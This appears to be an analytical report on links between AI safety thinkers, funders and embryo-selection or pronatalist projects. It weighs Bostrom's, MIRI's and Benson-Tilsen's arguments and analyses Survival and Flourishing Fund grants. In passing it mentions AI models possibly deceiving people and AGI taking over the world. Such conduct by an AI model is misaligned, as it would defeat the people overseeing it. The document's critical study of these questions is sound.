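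The 2014 paper does not recommend any of this. Its abstract describes an analysis of feasibility, timescale and social effects, and concludes that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. The chapter of *Superintelligence* that contains the table is also a forecast. Bostrom predicts that if only 0.25 per cent of births, about 9,000 American babies a year, came from iterated selection, the selected children would dominate the ranks of elite scientists and lawyers. He also imagines a government that breeds its citizens for obedience. He dismisses a traditional breeding programme because it would face "major political and moral hurdles" and take many generations.

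In a later chapter, Bostrom tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least as far as the risk from superintelligent AI is concerned. He reasons that enhancement would not change the outcome if it sped up everything equally, and would help only if it sped up work on controlling a superintelligent AI more than work on building one. He thinks it probably would, for two reasons. Builders can learn from experiments, while the control problem depends more on foresight and abstract reasoning, so extra ability should help more with control. More capable people are also more likely to see that the control problem needs solving.

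Bostrom made the argument more plainly for a general audience in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). He called enhancing human beings first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence, and suggested genetic engineering together with better institutions. Critics can therefore fairly cite him as a supporter of genetic enhancement, though they should cite these passages and not the table. His endorsement was hedged and covered other kinds of enhancement too. He also wanted mathematicians to start on the control problem immediately, without waiting for more intelligent people to work on it.

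### What MIRI and Yudkowsky have said

MIRI took a less favourable view than Bostrom in *New Paper* (2013), its post announcing the preprint. It wrote that iterated embryo selection might be one of only two technologies able to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of getting safe AI before the unsafe kind. The other was whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. But MIRI thought it "unclear" whether the change would be for better or worse. A smarter humanity might be wiser, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, because the work of building AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

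MIRI made this shared argument in its own name, so it is better evidence about MIRI than anything Benson-Tilsen wrote after leaving. It shows that MIRI considered genetic enhancement as a strategy and was undecided about it in 2013. The post contains no announcement of a programme or request for funding for the technology.

Readers of *Superintelligence* had similar doubts. In October 2014 an online group was reading the book with a guide from MIRI. Under *SRG 4*, one participant proposed finding out how efficiently money could speed up iterated selection, but was "pretty sure" that nobody should divert funds from the small amount then going to AI risk. Someone else replied that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. A third comment warned that many others would denounce any group that funded embryo selection.

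Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has been more positive. Benson-Tilsen reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky regards human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a main way, or the main way, to avoid extinction by AI, provided that somebody first delays AI. The very intelligent people it produced would then work out how to make AI safe. Benson-Tilsen lists this among his own reasons, under the heading "Deference", and begins, "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so." Benson-Tilsen, the founder of a genetics project, thus explicitly credits the founder of an AI safety institution with influencing his view of intelligence as a remedy for AI risk.

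### The Berkeley Genomics Project and Bootstrap Bio

Benson-Tilsen now says he regrets spending years "bashing my head against the AGI alignment problem" instead of working on enhancement. (Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people want.) The Berkeley Genomics Project, which he runs with his co-founder Rachel Reid, publishes arguments and technical surveys, holds talks, and tries to bring scientists, funders and entrepreneurs together. It has no laboratory. When he asked for donations in 2025, he was living on his savings, and he wrote that a minimal sum would let him "have an apartment for an additional month".

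According to the request, the project's immediate goal is to speed up germline engineering so that some people can be made much more intelligent, which is in turn meant to reduce existential risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen connects the two subjects explicitly, so no one has to infer the link from his career.

Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan made a similar case in an essay that spread widely online in 2023, and then founded Bootstrap Bio. Denecke told Mother Jones that the company had stopped operating for lack of funding. Malcolm and Simone Collins are the only early investors the magazine names.

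Mother Jones reports that the idea of breeding children to stop dangerous AI has attracted money from the billionaires who funded the AI boom. Yet Bootstrap Bio, which openly talked about intelligence and AI, ran out of money, while Preventive started with $30 million and a promise to work only on disease. Perhaps Preventive's investors share its stated aim. Jennifer Denbow, who researches reproductive technologies at California Polytechnic State University, doubts this. She "wouldn't take them at their word", because she thinks many of the people with money are ultimately interested in intelligence. Even if she is right, that doesn't mean they plan to make AI safe.

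### The case for cleverer people

The argument has four premises:

1. Present researchers cannot make superhuman AI safe.
2. Much more intelligent people could.
3. Genetics is the most feasible way to produce them.
4. There is enough time.

Benson-Tilsen's version of the first premise is very strong. His 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help compares solving alignment to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon, perhaps within 15 years. Denecke and Korpan claimed less, writing that a "very limited number of people" have the necessary intellect, which implies that some do. If they are right, it would be quicker to find and train more of those people than to wait for a new generation. Their version is easier to believe but gives less reason to edit embryos. Anyone at an AI safety institution who still works on alignment presumably rejects Benson-Tilsen's version,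 or at least hopes it is false.

Benson-Tilsen argues that intelligence would help because few possible courses of action lead to good outcomes. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He also thinks humanity will get only one attempt at AGI. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would learn from a failure that killed everyone. People would have to rely on theory instead of trial and error, and he thinks the amount of good theory they produce depends on their intelligence.

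On this argument, intelligence is valuable but not sufficient. Benson-Tilsen accepts that wisdom, sanity and persistence may matter as well, and that genetics offers less control over them. He argues in the *FAQ* that if enough parents choose higher intelligence, some of the children will happen to have the other qualities too. So the plan can't rely on a dozen carefully made prodigies, even if a dozen would be enough to solve the problem.

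He prefers embryos for practical reasons. He would probably leave reprogenetics to join an effort to make adults more intelligent if somebody launched one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But nobody knows which drug, implant or edit would work on an adult brain, which has lost much of its early flexibility. A researcher who tried one on a volunteer might wait a year for a single data point. Geneticists can instead compare the genes and abilities of people who are already alive. He concludes that genetic enhancement probably wouldn't need a full trial, in which researchers wait for the first enhanced children to grow up.

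A commenter on the *FAQ* disputed this, writing that existing studies measure many small effects in ordinary people and that it would be "a grave error" to assume the effects keep adding up when someone combines them all. Benson-Tilsen agrees that pushing any trait too far would be dangerous. He expects enhancement to level off once parents can shift several traits by several standard deviations.

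That limit is too high to answer the objection. Three standard deviations of IQ is 45 points. Herasight's best estimate is that a child whose score is one standard deviation higher gains 0.448 standard deviations of ability, so a 45-point gain would require a score 6.7 standard deviations above the parents' average. For typical parents, a score that high is so rare that we would not expect even one person in the world's present population to have it by chance. Studies of living people therefore can't show what ability it would produce. A trial could, but its results would not arrive until the children were nearly old enough to be researchers.

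### Whether there is time

Parents who conceive a child in 2027 could use only the embryo screening now on sale. The child would turn 20 in 2047 and would probably need several more years to become a useful researcher. Benson-Tilsen thinks strong germline engineering is unlikely to take longer than five to 20 years from 2025. If it arrived between 2030 and 2045, the first children to benefit would turn 20 between 2050 and 2065. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly allowed five to ten years to gather genetic data, ten for the practice to spread and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up, and concluded that enhancement would have little effect on society before the middle of the century.

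Benson-Tilsen told Mother Jones that he puts the odds of AI turning on humanity by 2050 at around 20 per cent. He admits in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, or by about 2041.

Forecasters polled in 2026 expect very capable AI somewhat later than that. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median answers, assuming it happens this century, of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. If the superforecasters' median is right, AI would overtake nine in ten mathematicians and AI safety researchers in the year the child conceived in 2027 turns 20. But such AI might still fall short of what Benson-Tilsen means by AGI,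 which he thinks would probably take over the world soon after somebody built it.

He also uses a calculation to argue that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come first. He assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and that its arrival is fatal unless enhanced people have already solved the problem. If work done now means they solve it in 40 years instead of 50, that work saves the world if AGI arrives in the ten years between. With an annual chance of 5 per cent, the work raises the chance of survival by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about five percentage points. With an annual chance of 10 per cent, the increase is about one point. The same calculation can be applied to the other forecasts, counting from 2026 and treating the superforecasters' milestone as if it were AGI.

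| Basis | Chance of AGI each year | Chance it has not come by 2066 | Risk averted by a solution in 2066 instead of 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's aggressive example | 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| Benson-Tilsen's main example | 5% | 13% | 5.2 points |
| Superforecasters' median of 2047 | 3.2% | 27% | 7.5 points |
| His own 20 per cent by 2050 | 0.9% | 69% | 6.1 points |

The forecasts from 2026 favor his argument. If the annual chance is constant, the saving can't exceed about eight points, and the superforecasters' date gives a saving close to that. Someone who finds those forecasts reasonable can't dismiss enhancement merely because children take 20 years to grow up.

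But the figures in the last column hold only if work done now gains ten years and the enhanced generation is certain to succeed by 2066. If the chance of success were one in ten, the 7.5 points would become 0.75. Most of the uncertainty is in the chance of success, which nobody has a good way to estimate. The plan also does nothing if AGI arrives before 2066, which is more likely than not in three of the four rows.

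Benson-Tilsen therefore wants a pause in AI development first, and calls it a top priority. He thinks humanity should use the time for genetic enhancement. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on a delay. For them, the fourth premise is that governments can create enough time, a political claim that has little to do with genetics.

Recent progress makes it harder to doubt that AGI is close, as Benson-Tilsen does in the *FAQ* on the grounds that today's systems mostly copy skills from human examples and remain far behind people at producing good new concepts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof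 was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematics is the field in which MIRI hoped exceptional people would make the difference, and a system that can do this kind of mathematics is not obviously short of new ideas.

The proof also raises the possibility of having AI do the alignment research instead. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably reply that nobody had to trust Claude on Alpöge's proof, because a computer could check every step. No such checker exists for the claim that an AI is safe, so researchers would be relying on a system whose own safety was in doubt. His case for human researchers is stronger if it rests on this problem of trust than if it rests on humans remaining more capable than AI.

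### Whether cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner

MIRI's 2013 worry still applies. Bostrom granted that human enhancement "would hasten the day when machines overtake us". He and MIRI disagreed about the net effect, but each could be right about a different kind of work. Bostrom thought the control problem depended on rare insight, and a few people of unprecedented ability would help most with that. MIRI thought teams could divide the work of building AI, which is where a large number of moderately cleverer people would help most. To the extent that Nucleus's and Herasight's products work, they produce moderately cleverer people rather than people of unprecedented ability.

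Benson-Tilsen starts his reply with what he calls a three-line proof, though he adds that it isn't really a proof. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one. So more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. This applies the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to devise for arguments about enhancement.

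The first line conflicts with his own view of alignment. If nobody alive can make AI safe, a slightly less intelligent humanity would be no less able to do so, and would take longer to build the AI that kills everyone. On his premises, extra intelligence helps with alignment only once someone is intelligent enough to solve it. Below that level, it mainly speeds up AI development. He could answer that less intelligent people would also be worse at agreeing on a ban. That is possible, but then the test alone doesn't settle the matter.

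He also replies that if human geniuses were already curing diseases and creating abundance, companies would find it harder to justify AGI, and that cleverer AI researchers would be quicker to notice that they were building a "self-detonating terabomb" and would stop. There is some evidence against the second reply. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that nobody understands AI models well enough to predict or rule out behaviour such as deception, yet his company went on building them. Benson-Tilsen allows that clever people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but people can also understand a danger without deceiving themselves and still think it better to build the technology than to leave it to others.

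His least convincing reply is that the objection seems "a bit insincere". He writes that anyone who thought society used intelligence for bad ends should spend all their time fixing society. But people can doubt a plan without taking on a larger one, and MIRI itself had raised the objection while employing people to work on the problem. To his credit, he has also written a second part on why amplification might increase the risk. In *New cause area*, his 2026 appeal to effective altruists, he says he is still not sure of the answer.

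### A few researchers or a better population

Historical eugenicists wanted to improve a whole population, or stop what they saw as its decline. The AI argument seems to need far fewer people. Benson-Tilsen told one of his project's supporters that alignment could in principle be solved "in a basement with 10 geniuses". When a reader of *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project raises IQ for less than a dollar a point, Benson-Tilsen called that fantastic but said his main interest was in having more "very very smart people". Someone who cared mostly about the average would prioritize reducing lead exposure, especially as Nucleus and Herasight were charging around $9,000 per IQ point in 2025.

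The contrast is less sharp in the rest of his writing, where he wants a more intelligent population as well as the ten geniuses. The reversal test concerns the intelligence of humanity in general, and in the argument from abundance he imagines "millions of geniuses". He also appeals to scale to answer the problem that intelligence may not come with wisdom. He says he would favour reprogenetics even if AI posed no danger, because it could prevent disease and help people to solve other problems.

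Benson-Tilsen says he opposes paying particular types of people to have children or not to have them, and he does not express the old fear that the wrong people are having children. Malcolm Collins does express that fear, and combines it with the argument from AI. According to Mother Jones, he predicted on his podcast in 2024 that "the dumb ones" would make up more and more of the population and would build bureaucracies that got in the way of geniuses. This resembles the complaints of early eugenicists. Collins and Benson-Tilsen both think humanity needs greater intelligence to survive AI, so supporting the AI argument doesn't by itself show which of these attitudes a person holds.

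### The safeguards and their critics

Benson-Tilsen avoids the word "enhancement" because it presumes that someone has decided what counts as better. He defines eugenics as an ideology in which people in power judge which traits are good, and contrasts it with "genomic emancipation", in which parents decide. He also proposes a "motivational firewall" between his reasons and his methods. Under it, he can hope that cleverer children will save the world, but nobody should use that hope to pressure a couple about which child to have.

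The firewall could limit what his plan achieves. He expects many parents to care more about a child's health and happiness than about intelligence, and if they choose accordingly, there will be fewer geniuses. A government that believed his argument about extinction would be tempted to encourage parents to select for intelligence instead. He would object on principle, but the government could point to the urgency of the AI argument.

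In the discussion under the *FAQ*, he lists measures to make the technology go well:

- lobbying for a legal principle of "genomic liberty";
- developing stronger methods, partly because he expects them to lower the price;
- research to make polygenic scores work equally well for people of all ancestries;
- professional norms against pressuring parents, perhaps with an outside auditor to enforce them.

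He also wants a liberal and diverse democracy to develop the technology first.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that Benson-Tilsen meant well but told him, "you aren't in charge of society". The critic imagined Bulgaria adopting genetic amplification while Romania banned it, and expected the Bulgarians to start treating Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that the resulting children would vary too much to form a distinct class, though he conceded that he had not investigated this worry. Another member wanted the subject dropped, writing that repeated discussion of "any form of eugenics" drives people away from effective altruism and damages its work in poor countries. This member was tired of having to say so every six months.

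Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology from even a well-meaning entrepreneur. After a long pause, he called it "an interesting question I haven't thought that much about". This is a serious gap because private investors fund most embryo editing work in the United States, where Congress has barred federal funding. His measures address price, accuracy and pressure on parents. An auditor could enforce them on a clinic that wanted its approval, but would have little power over an owner who didn't.

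## Who funds pronatalism, embryo technology and AI safety

Investors in embryo companies rarely have to disclose what else they fund. Giving by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who became rich as a co-founder of Skype, is easier to trace because he donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes a ledger of its grants since 2019. Most of the largest grants are for AI safety, but the ledger also lists a $482,000 grant from Tallinn to Pronatalist.org, Malcolm and Simone Collins's organisation, and two larger grants for work on human reproduction. These three grants make up about 1 per cent of the money granted.

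### Tallinn and his fund

Tallinn began to worry about AI after investing early in DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought. According to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), Tallinn went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also gave money to MIRI and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and was an early backer of OpenAI.

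The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had financed. Andrew Critch, who set it up with Tallinn's support, had been a research fellow at MIRI. The fund collects applications, recruits people to assess them and recommends grants to donors, who supply the money. Tallinn has been the main donor throughout. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in 2026.

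The fund's stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which it interprets broadly. Its grants include $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and $20,000 for a cave exploration society. It funds both many AI safety institutions and a few projects concerned with births or reproduction. It does no AI research itself, so it is not an AI safety institution.

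### The relevant grants

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Work | Counted under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronatalist.org | 2022 | $482,000 | Campaigning for higher birth rates | Narrow and broad rules |
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | 2023 | $700,000 | Research on how eggs and sperm form | Narrow and broad rules |
| Ovelle Bio | 2025 | $667,000 | Probably growing human eggs from stem cells | Narrow and broad rules |
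| Institute for Family Studies | 2026 | $295,000 | Research and advocacy on marriage and family | Broad rule only |
| Whylome | 2022 | $345,000 | Unclear | Broad rule only, as an upper limit |

The narrow rule counts recipients whose main work is pronatalism or reproductive technology. The broad rule adds any recipient that might have a substantial connection to either.

The Church Lab team works in the laboratory of Harvard geneticist George Church. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. If scientists could induce it reliably in stem cells, they could make eggs for women who have none. Doing so would also remove the main technical obstacle to Shulman's iterated embryo selection. A donor might care about either use, and the ledger does not record which one Tallinn had in mind.

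Ovelle appears to be a start-up with a similar goal, but the fund does not describe its work, so it less clearly fits the narrow rule. The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank with a wider interest in family life. Whylome may work on genomics, judging by its name, but that is not enough to classify it. Including it shows how large the total could be if its work concerns embryos.

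The grants in the ledger total about $214.1 million, including pledges that the fund will pay only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Grants counted under the narrow rule come to $1.849 million, or 0.9 per cent of the total, and those counted under the broad rule come to $2.489 million, or 1.2 per cent. Without Ovelle, the narrow share would be 0.6 per cent.

Calculating the total differently makes little difference to the shares. Without the conditional pledges, the total is $195.7 million and the shares are 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. Moskovitz contributed about $29 million of the full total in 2026, none of it to the five recipients in the table, and excluding his money raises the narrow share to 1.0 per cent. The ledger also omits $9.62 million in grants because a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*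 includes them in the fund's announced total for late 2023. Adding them would lower the narrow share slightly.

FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, received about $6.3 million, more than three times the narrow total. Grants for MIRI's general support come to about $2.5 million, more than half of it in a conditional pledge. Pronatalism and embryo technology are therefore not main purposes of the fund.

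In the second half of 2022, Pronatalist.org received the sixth largest of the fund's 28 grants, about 5 per cent of the money in that round. The grant was a tiny share of Tallinn's giving, but it could have paid for most of Pronatalist.org's work because the organisation was new.

The ledger also covers only the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the 1 per cent figure can't be generalised to AI safety philanthropy as a whole. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is a larger funder of AI safety and has its own grants database.

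### Who approved the grants

The people who assess applications, called recommenders, change from round to round. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant could do with its first dollars and how quickly the benefit would fall as it received more. They then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, and these determine how much of his money each of them directs. Software turns all the estimates into proposed grants, and Tallinn can change the amounts before he pays.

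One enthusiastic recommender may therefore win an applicant a large grant even if the others see little value in it. The fund intends this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), which announced the Pronatalist.org grant, says that the method generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants "do not especially represent" the group's average opinion. Six people took part in that round, but the grant isn't evidence that most of them wanted to support the Collinses.

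Three of the six, including Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, agreed to publish their names. The fund did not reveal who supported which applicant, so Garrabrant's participation doesn't show whether he favoured the Collinses' grant, opposed it or had no view.

A recommender who objects to a grant can have the fund mark it with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) placed one beside a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, an environmental group, in the first half of that year. The next round had no asterisks, so nobody publicly objected to the Pronatalist.org grant. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because a recommender may think a grant is foolish but not want a public argument about it, especially if they have chosen to remain anonymous. Still, all six recommenders could easily have dissociated themselves from the grant, and none did.

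The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down the $667,000 for Ovelle by track, the fund's term for a group of recommenders. The six people on the Main Track recommended $559,000, and the three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track recommended nothing. The other $108,000 came from a simulated recommender, which the software creates by averaging the estimates of all twelve people.

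That last amount makes it less likely that a single enthusiast was responsible. About 3 per cent of the simulated recommender's $3.58 million went to Ovelle, compared with 1.9 per cent of the whole round. None went to MIRI, which received $1.6 million in the same round, almost all from the Freedom Track. One very high estimate can raise an average, and a zero may mean only that an applicant already had enough from other recommenders. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that Ovelle's support was unusually narrow.

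Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, an AI safety institution. The fund again didn't publish individual recommendations, so the record shows only that both men belonged to a group that recommended money for Ovelle. One or both may have voted against it. If the two asterisks beside Ovelle's name mean what they did in 2022, two recommenders objected publicly, which nobody had done over the Collinses.

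The fund also pays many applicants an advance, called a speculation grant, before the recommenders finish their work. People chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers approve these advances. Pronatalist.org's advance was $50,000 and Ovelle's was $305,000, one of the largest in the 2025 round. So at least one approver thought well enough of Ovelle to commit a large sum early.

The three grants counted under the narrow rule each came from a separate round. One eccentric recommender could explain any single grant, but the repetition suggests that Tallinn, or several people he trusts, had a continuing interest.

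### The fund's stated reason for human enhancement

The ledger entries for these grants list their purpose as "general support" and don't mention AI, intelligence or the birth rate. A critic who believes Tallinn paid for lab-grown eggs to breed AI safety researchers is therefore guessing at his motive, as is a defender who believes he wanted to help infertile couples.

The fund was more explicit in 2026, when it invited applications for a new programme on "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with Tallinn as the donor and a budget of $2 million to $4 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). It warned that AI could replace the human species and argued that enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers a way "for humans to keep pace with AI" economically and ecologically.

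This is much better evidence than the earlier grants because a major funder of AI safety gives the danger of AI as a reason to pay for making people more intelligent.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, is one of several recommenders for the round and can't award money by himself. He has publicly invited applications for work on reprogenetics, including research on making eggs and sperm and on engineering chromosomes. He is also open to other methods, such as brain implants.

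Benson-Tilsen himself hopes that a few extraordinarily intelligent people will work out how to make AI safe. In its announcement, the fund instead hopes that humanity in general will remain competitive with AI. That is much harder to achieve through embryo technology, because AI would go on improving while the children grew up.

"Self-enhancement" also does not describe embryo selection well. The announcement's examples include eyeglasses, antibiotics and paper, which people use to improve their own lives, whereas parents who choose or edit an embryo are deciding for somebody else. The announcement does not mention embryos, parents or birth rates. In it, the fund asks for technical work and for philosophical research on how people should use enhancement. The fund announced the round alongside others on climate change and animal welfare, each with the same budget, as part of an effort to support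 causes it had previously neglected.

The fund expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026, and the mid-November ledger included none of them. If the whole budget went to reproductive technology, the narrow share would rise from 0.9 per cent to between 1.8 and 2.7 per cent. It could rise further, since the fund often exceeds its budgets. The main round of 2026 distributed $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. But if the round mostly paid for brain implants, it would have little to do with choosing children.

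### The grant to an AI fairness conference

In 2024 Tallinn also gave $75,000 to ACM FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Gebru has published some of her best-known work there. The grant came from the fund's Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without requiring them to apply.

Taking a donor's money does not by itself make MIRI or FAR AI responsible for everything else that donor supports. If it did, FAccT would be responsible for Pronatalist.org, and the Collinses would be supporters of research on algorithmic bias, and nobody believes either.

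A critic could reply that FAccT received one modest grant, whereas Tallinn has supported some AI safety institutions for years, and their staff help to decide where his money goes. Both points are fair, since a long relationship or a seat among the recommenders can show more than a single payment does. But then the evidence is the relationship or the seat, and the critic has to establish it for each institution rather than just list grants from the same donor.

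Besides FAccT, the fund also supported a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell, giving it $170,000 in 2025. The Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million that year, some of it to AI safety organisations. That $1.8 million is almost as much as Pronatalist.org, the Church Lab team and Ovelle received in all years combined.

Between 2018 and 2020 Tallinn gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on bias, transparency and privacy. Explaining the gift, he told Kahn that making present systems easier to understand might also make it safer to deploy something more intelligent than people. He evidently connects causes that other people treat as rivals, so it would not be surprising if he also connected AI risk with human reproduction. But showing that he did so in 2022 would require a similar statement from him about the Collinses.

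### The private investors

The backers of genetic optimisation whom Mother Jones lists are also heavily invested in AI. Elon Musk is also relevant, although as a reported customer of an embryo company rather than a known backer. Some of these men have given money to reduce the dangers of AI, while others are known only for developing or investing in it.

| Person | Pronatalism or embryo technology | AI development | Donations related to AI safety |
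|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Pronatalist.org (2022), Church Lab team (2023), Ovelle (2025) | Early investor in DeepMind, early backer of OpenAI | Main donor to the fund since 2019; also gave to MIRI |
| Peter Thiel | His firm led Nucleus's $3.5 million seed round, around 2021 | Investor | MIRI |
| Vitalik Buterin | Backer, company not named | Investor | Future of Life Institute |
| Elon Musk | Reported customer of Orchid | Co-founded OpenAI (2015), founded xAI (2023) | Future of Life Institute, Future of Humanity Institute |
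| Sam Altman | Early investor in Genomic Prediction; Preventive (2025) | Heads OpenAI | — |
| Brian Armstrong | Preventive (2025) | Investor | — |
| Marc Andreessen | Backer, company not named | Investor | — |

A dash means that coverage of the man's embryo investments mentions no such donation, though he may have made one. OpenAI, which Altman runs, pays for safety research, but that is company spending, not a personal gift.

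Altman, Armstrong and Andreessen are therefore poor evidence about who funds AI safety institutions, though they are better evidence for Torres and Gebru's broader charge. Tallinn, Musk, Buterin and Thiel are more relevant to AI safety, but they have also invested in AI or founded companies that build it. An interest in ambitious technology would explain much of the pattern in the table without a shared theory of who should have children.

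#### Thiel

Besides his links to Nucleus and Orchid, Thiel has an older one to Cathy Tie, who launched Manhattan Genomics in 2025. She used a grant from him to leave college at 18 and build an earlier company, which analysed rare mutations and cancer genes. Manhattan Genomics has not disclosed its investors, and the grant does not show that Thiel has a stake in it.

Mother Jones gives no dates or amounts for Thiel's donations to MIRI, and Nucleus did not exist until about 2020. If Thiel had stopped giving to MIRI by then, his money connects the two organisations only because his interests changed. MIRI could not have known when it accepted his donations that he would later invest in Nucleus. Tallinn is a more useful example for critics because he has supported MIRI and reproductive projects at the same time, funding both MIRI and Ovelle in the same round in 2025.

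#### Musk

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Kahn also names him as a funder of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to news reports, he also gave $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin for population research. If those reports are right, he has supported both AI safety and the study of falling birth rates. But a grant for population research needn't support selective pronatalism, since economists can study the causes and consequences of low fertility without preferring the children of clever parents.

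He has been more cautious about genetics as a business. Mother Jones reports that he avoided working on genetic optimisation himself because of what he called "the Hitler problem". He could still be a customer for such services, and his worry may have been about publicity rather than ethics. But there is no report that he has invested in an embryo company, so critics who call him a funder of embryo screening are going beyond the evidence.

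#### The amounts

Investments in embryo editing are much larger than Tallinn's grants. Preventive's initial $30 million is about 16 times the narrow total in the ledger. Mother Jones reports that $36.5 billion flowed into these start-ups in 2024, citing the market research firm Astute Analytica. That would be enough to give more than 1,200 companies the same initial funding as Preventive. The figure almost certainly covers a much wider business than screening or editing embryos, and it is useless for estimating spending on choosing children for intelligence.

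### How a donor might influence AI safety institutions

Shared funding may matter even if the recipients had no say in their donor's other grants. An institute that relies on Tallinn may hesitate to criticise a project he likes, even without any threat from him. Donors also shape a field by deciding which organisations survive. If Tallinn preferred researchers who favoured genetic enhancement, such researchers could become more common in AI safety without any institution adopting a policy on the subject.

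This suspicion is reasonable, but the ledger contains little evidence for it. Tallinn's grants go to organisations with very different aims. They include PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and research groups that work with the companies building it. A donor who wanted the field to agree with him would be unlikely to fund so many people who disagree with one another. The ledger isn't conclusive, though, because it omits rejected applications. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would be a better test of whether an interest in enhancement improved their chances.

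The recipients also have some responsibility. Because the ledger is public, any institute that has accepted Tallinn's money since late 2022 could have learned that he also paid the Collinses. By accepting the money, it showed that it did not consider that grant a reason to refuse. Many charities would make the same choice, including some that dislike pronatalism, because refusing would not reduce Pronatalist.org's funding.

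Faculty AI shows how easily this kind of inference can go wrong. Under an earlier name, the company worked for the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. In 2020, Tallinn's investment firm owned nearly 9 per cent of the company, and he was also giving money to MIRI. These ties don't show that MIRI supported Britain leaving.

The enhancement round is different because its written purpose is to advance human enhancement. An AI safety institution that applied would be asking for money for that purpose, and could not plausibly say that it had merely accepted a gift from somebody with other interests. The list of successful applicants will therefore be worth checking for AI safety institutions.

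## Staff, research programmes and events at AI safety institutions

An institute's publications and staff are better evidence of its aims than its donors' other gifts. A fair check of them fixes the sample first, so that nobody can drop an institution after seeing the result. This sample has thirteen institutions. Eight are independent research groups: MIRI, Redwood Research, METR, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Apollo Research and GovAI. Two more are the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The other three are the safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

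An institution would count as overlapping if its published programme includes work on fertility, embryo selection or genetic enhancement, or if one of its current leaders works on such a project. The results so far cover part of MIRI's record and no other institution.

| Institution | Births or genetics in its programme | Current leaders working on such projects | Source and date of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
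| MIRI | None in the titles of its 2025 articles; one paper announced in 2013 | None identified, from a partial staff list | MIRI's publication list and its MIRI team page of December 2024; checked December 2026 |
| Redwood Research, METR, Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Apollo Research, GovAI | Not checked | Not checked | — |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Not checked | Not checked | — |
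| UK AI Security Institute | Not checked | Not checked | — |
| Safety teams of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Not checked | Not checked | — |

Where this section says "not checked", there may still be something to find. It would be surprising if a government body that tests AI models had a programme on embryos, but the critics' complaint is that people trust these institutions' reputations too readily.

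### MIRI's programme and its people

MIRI is relevant here because Carl Shulman and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen both worked there. It lists four articles for 2025. The first proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Another describes what governments would need technically to halt dangerous AI work, and a third estimates how much computing power it takes to discover better algorithms. The fourth is an agenda of research questions about avoiding extinction. None of the titles refers to heredity or birth rates, but the articles could still discuss human enhancement, most likely in the agenda.

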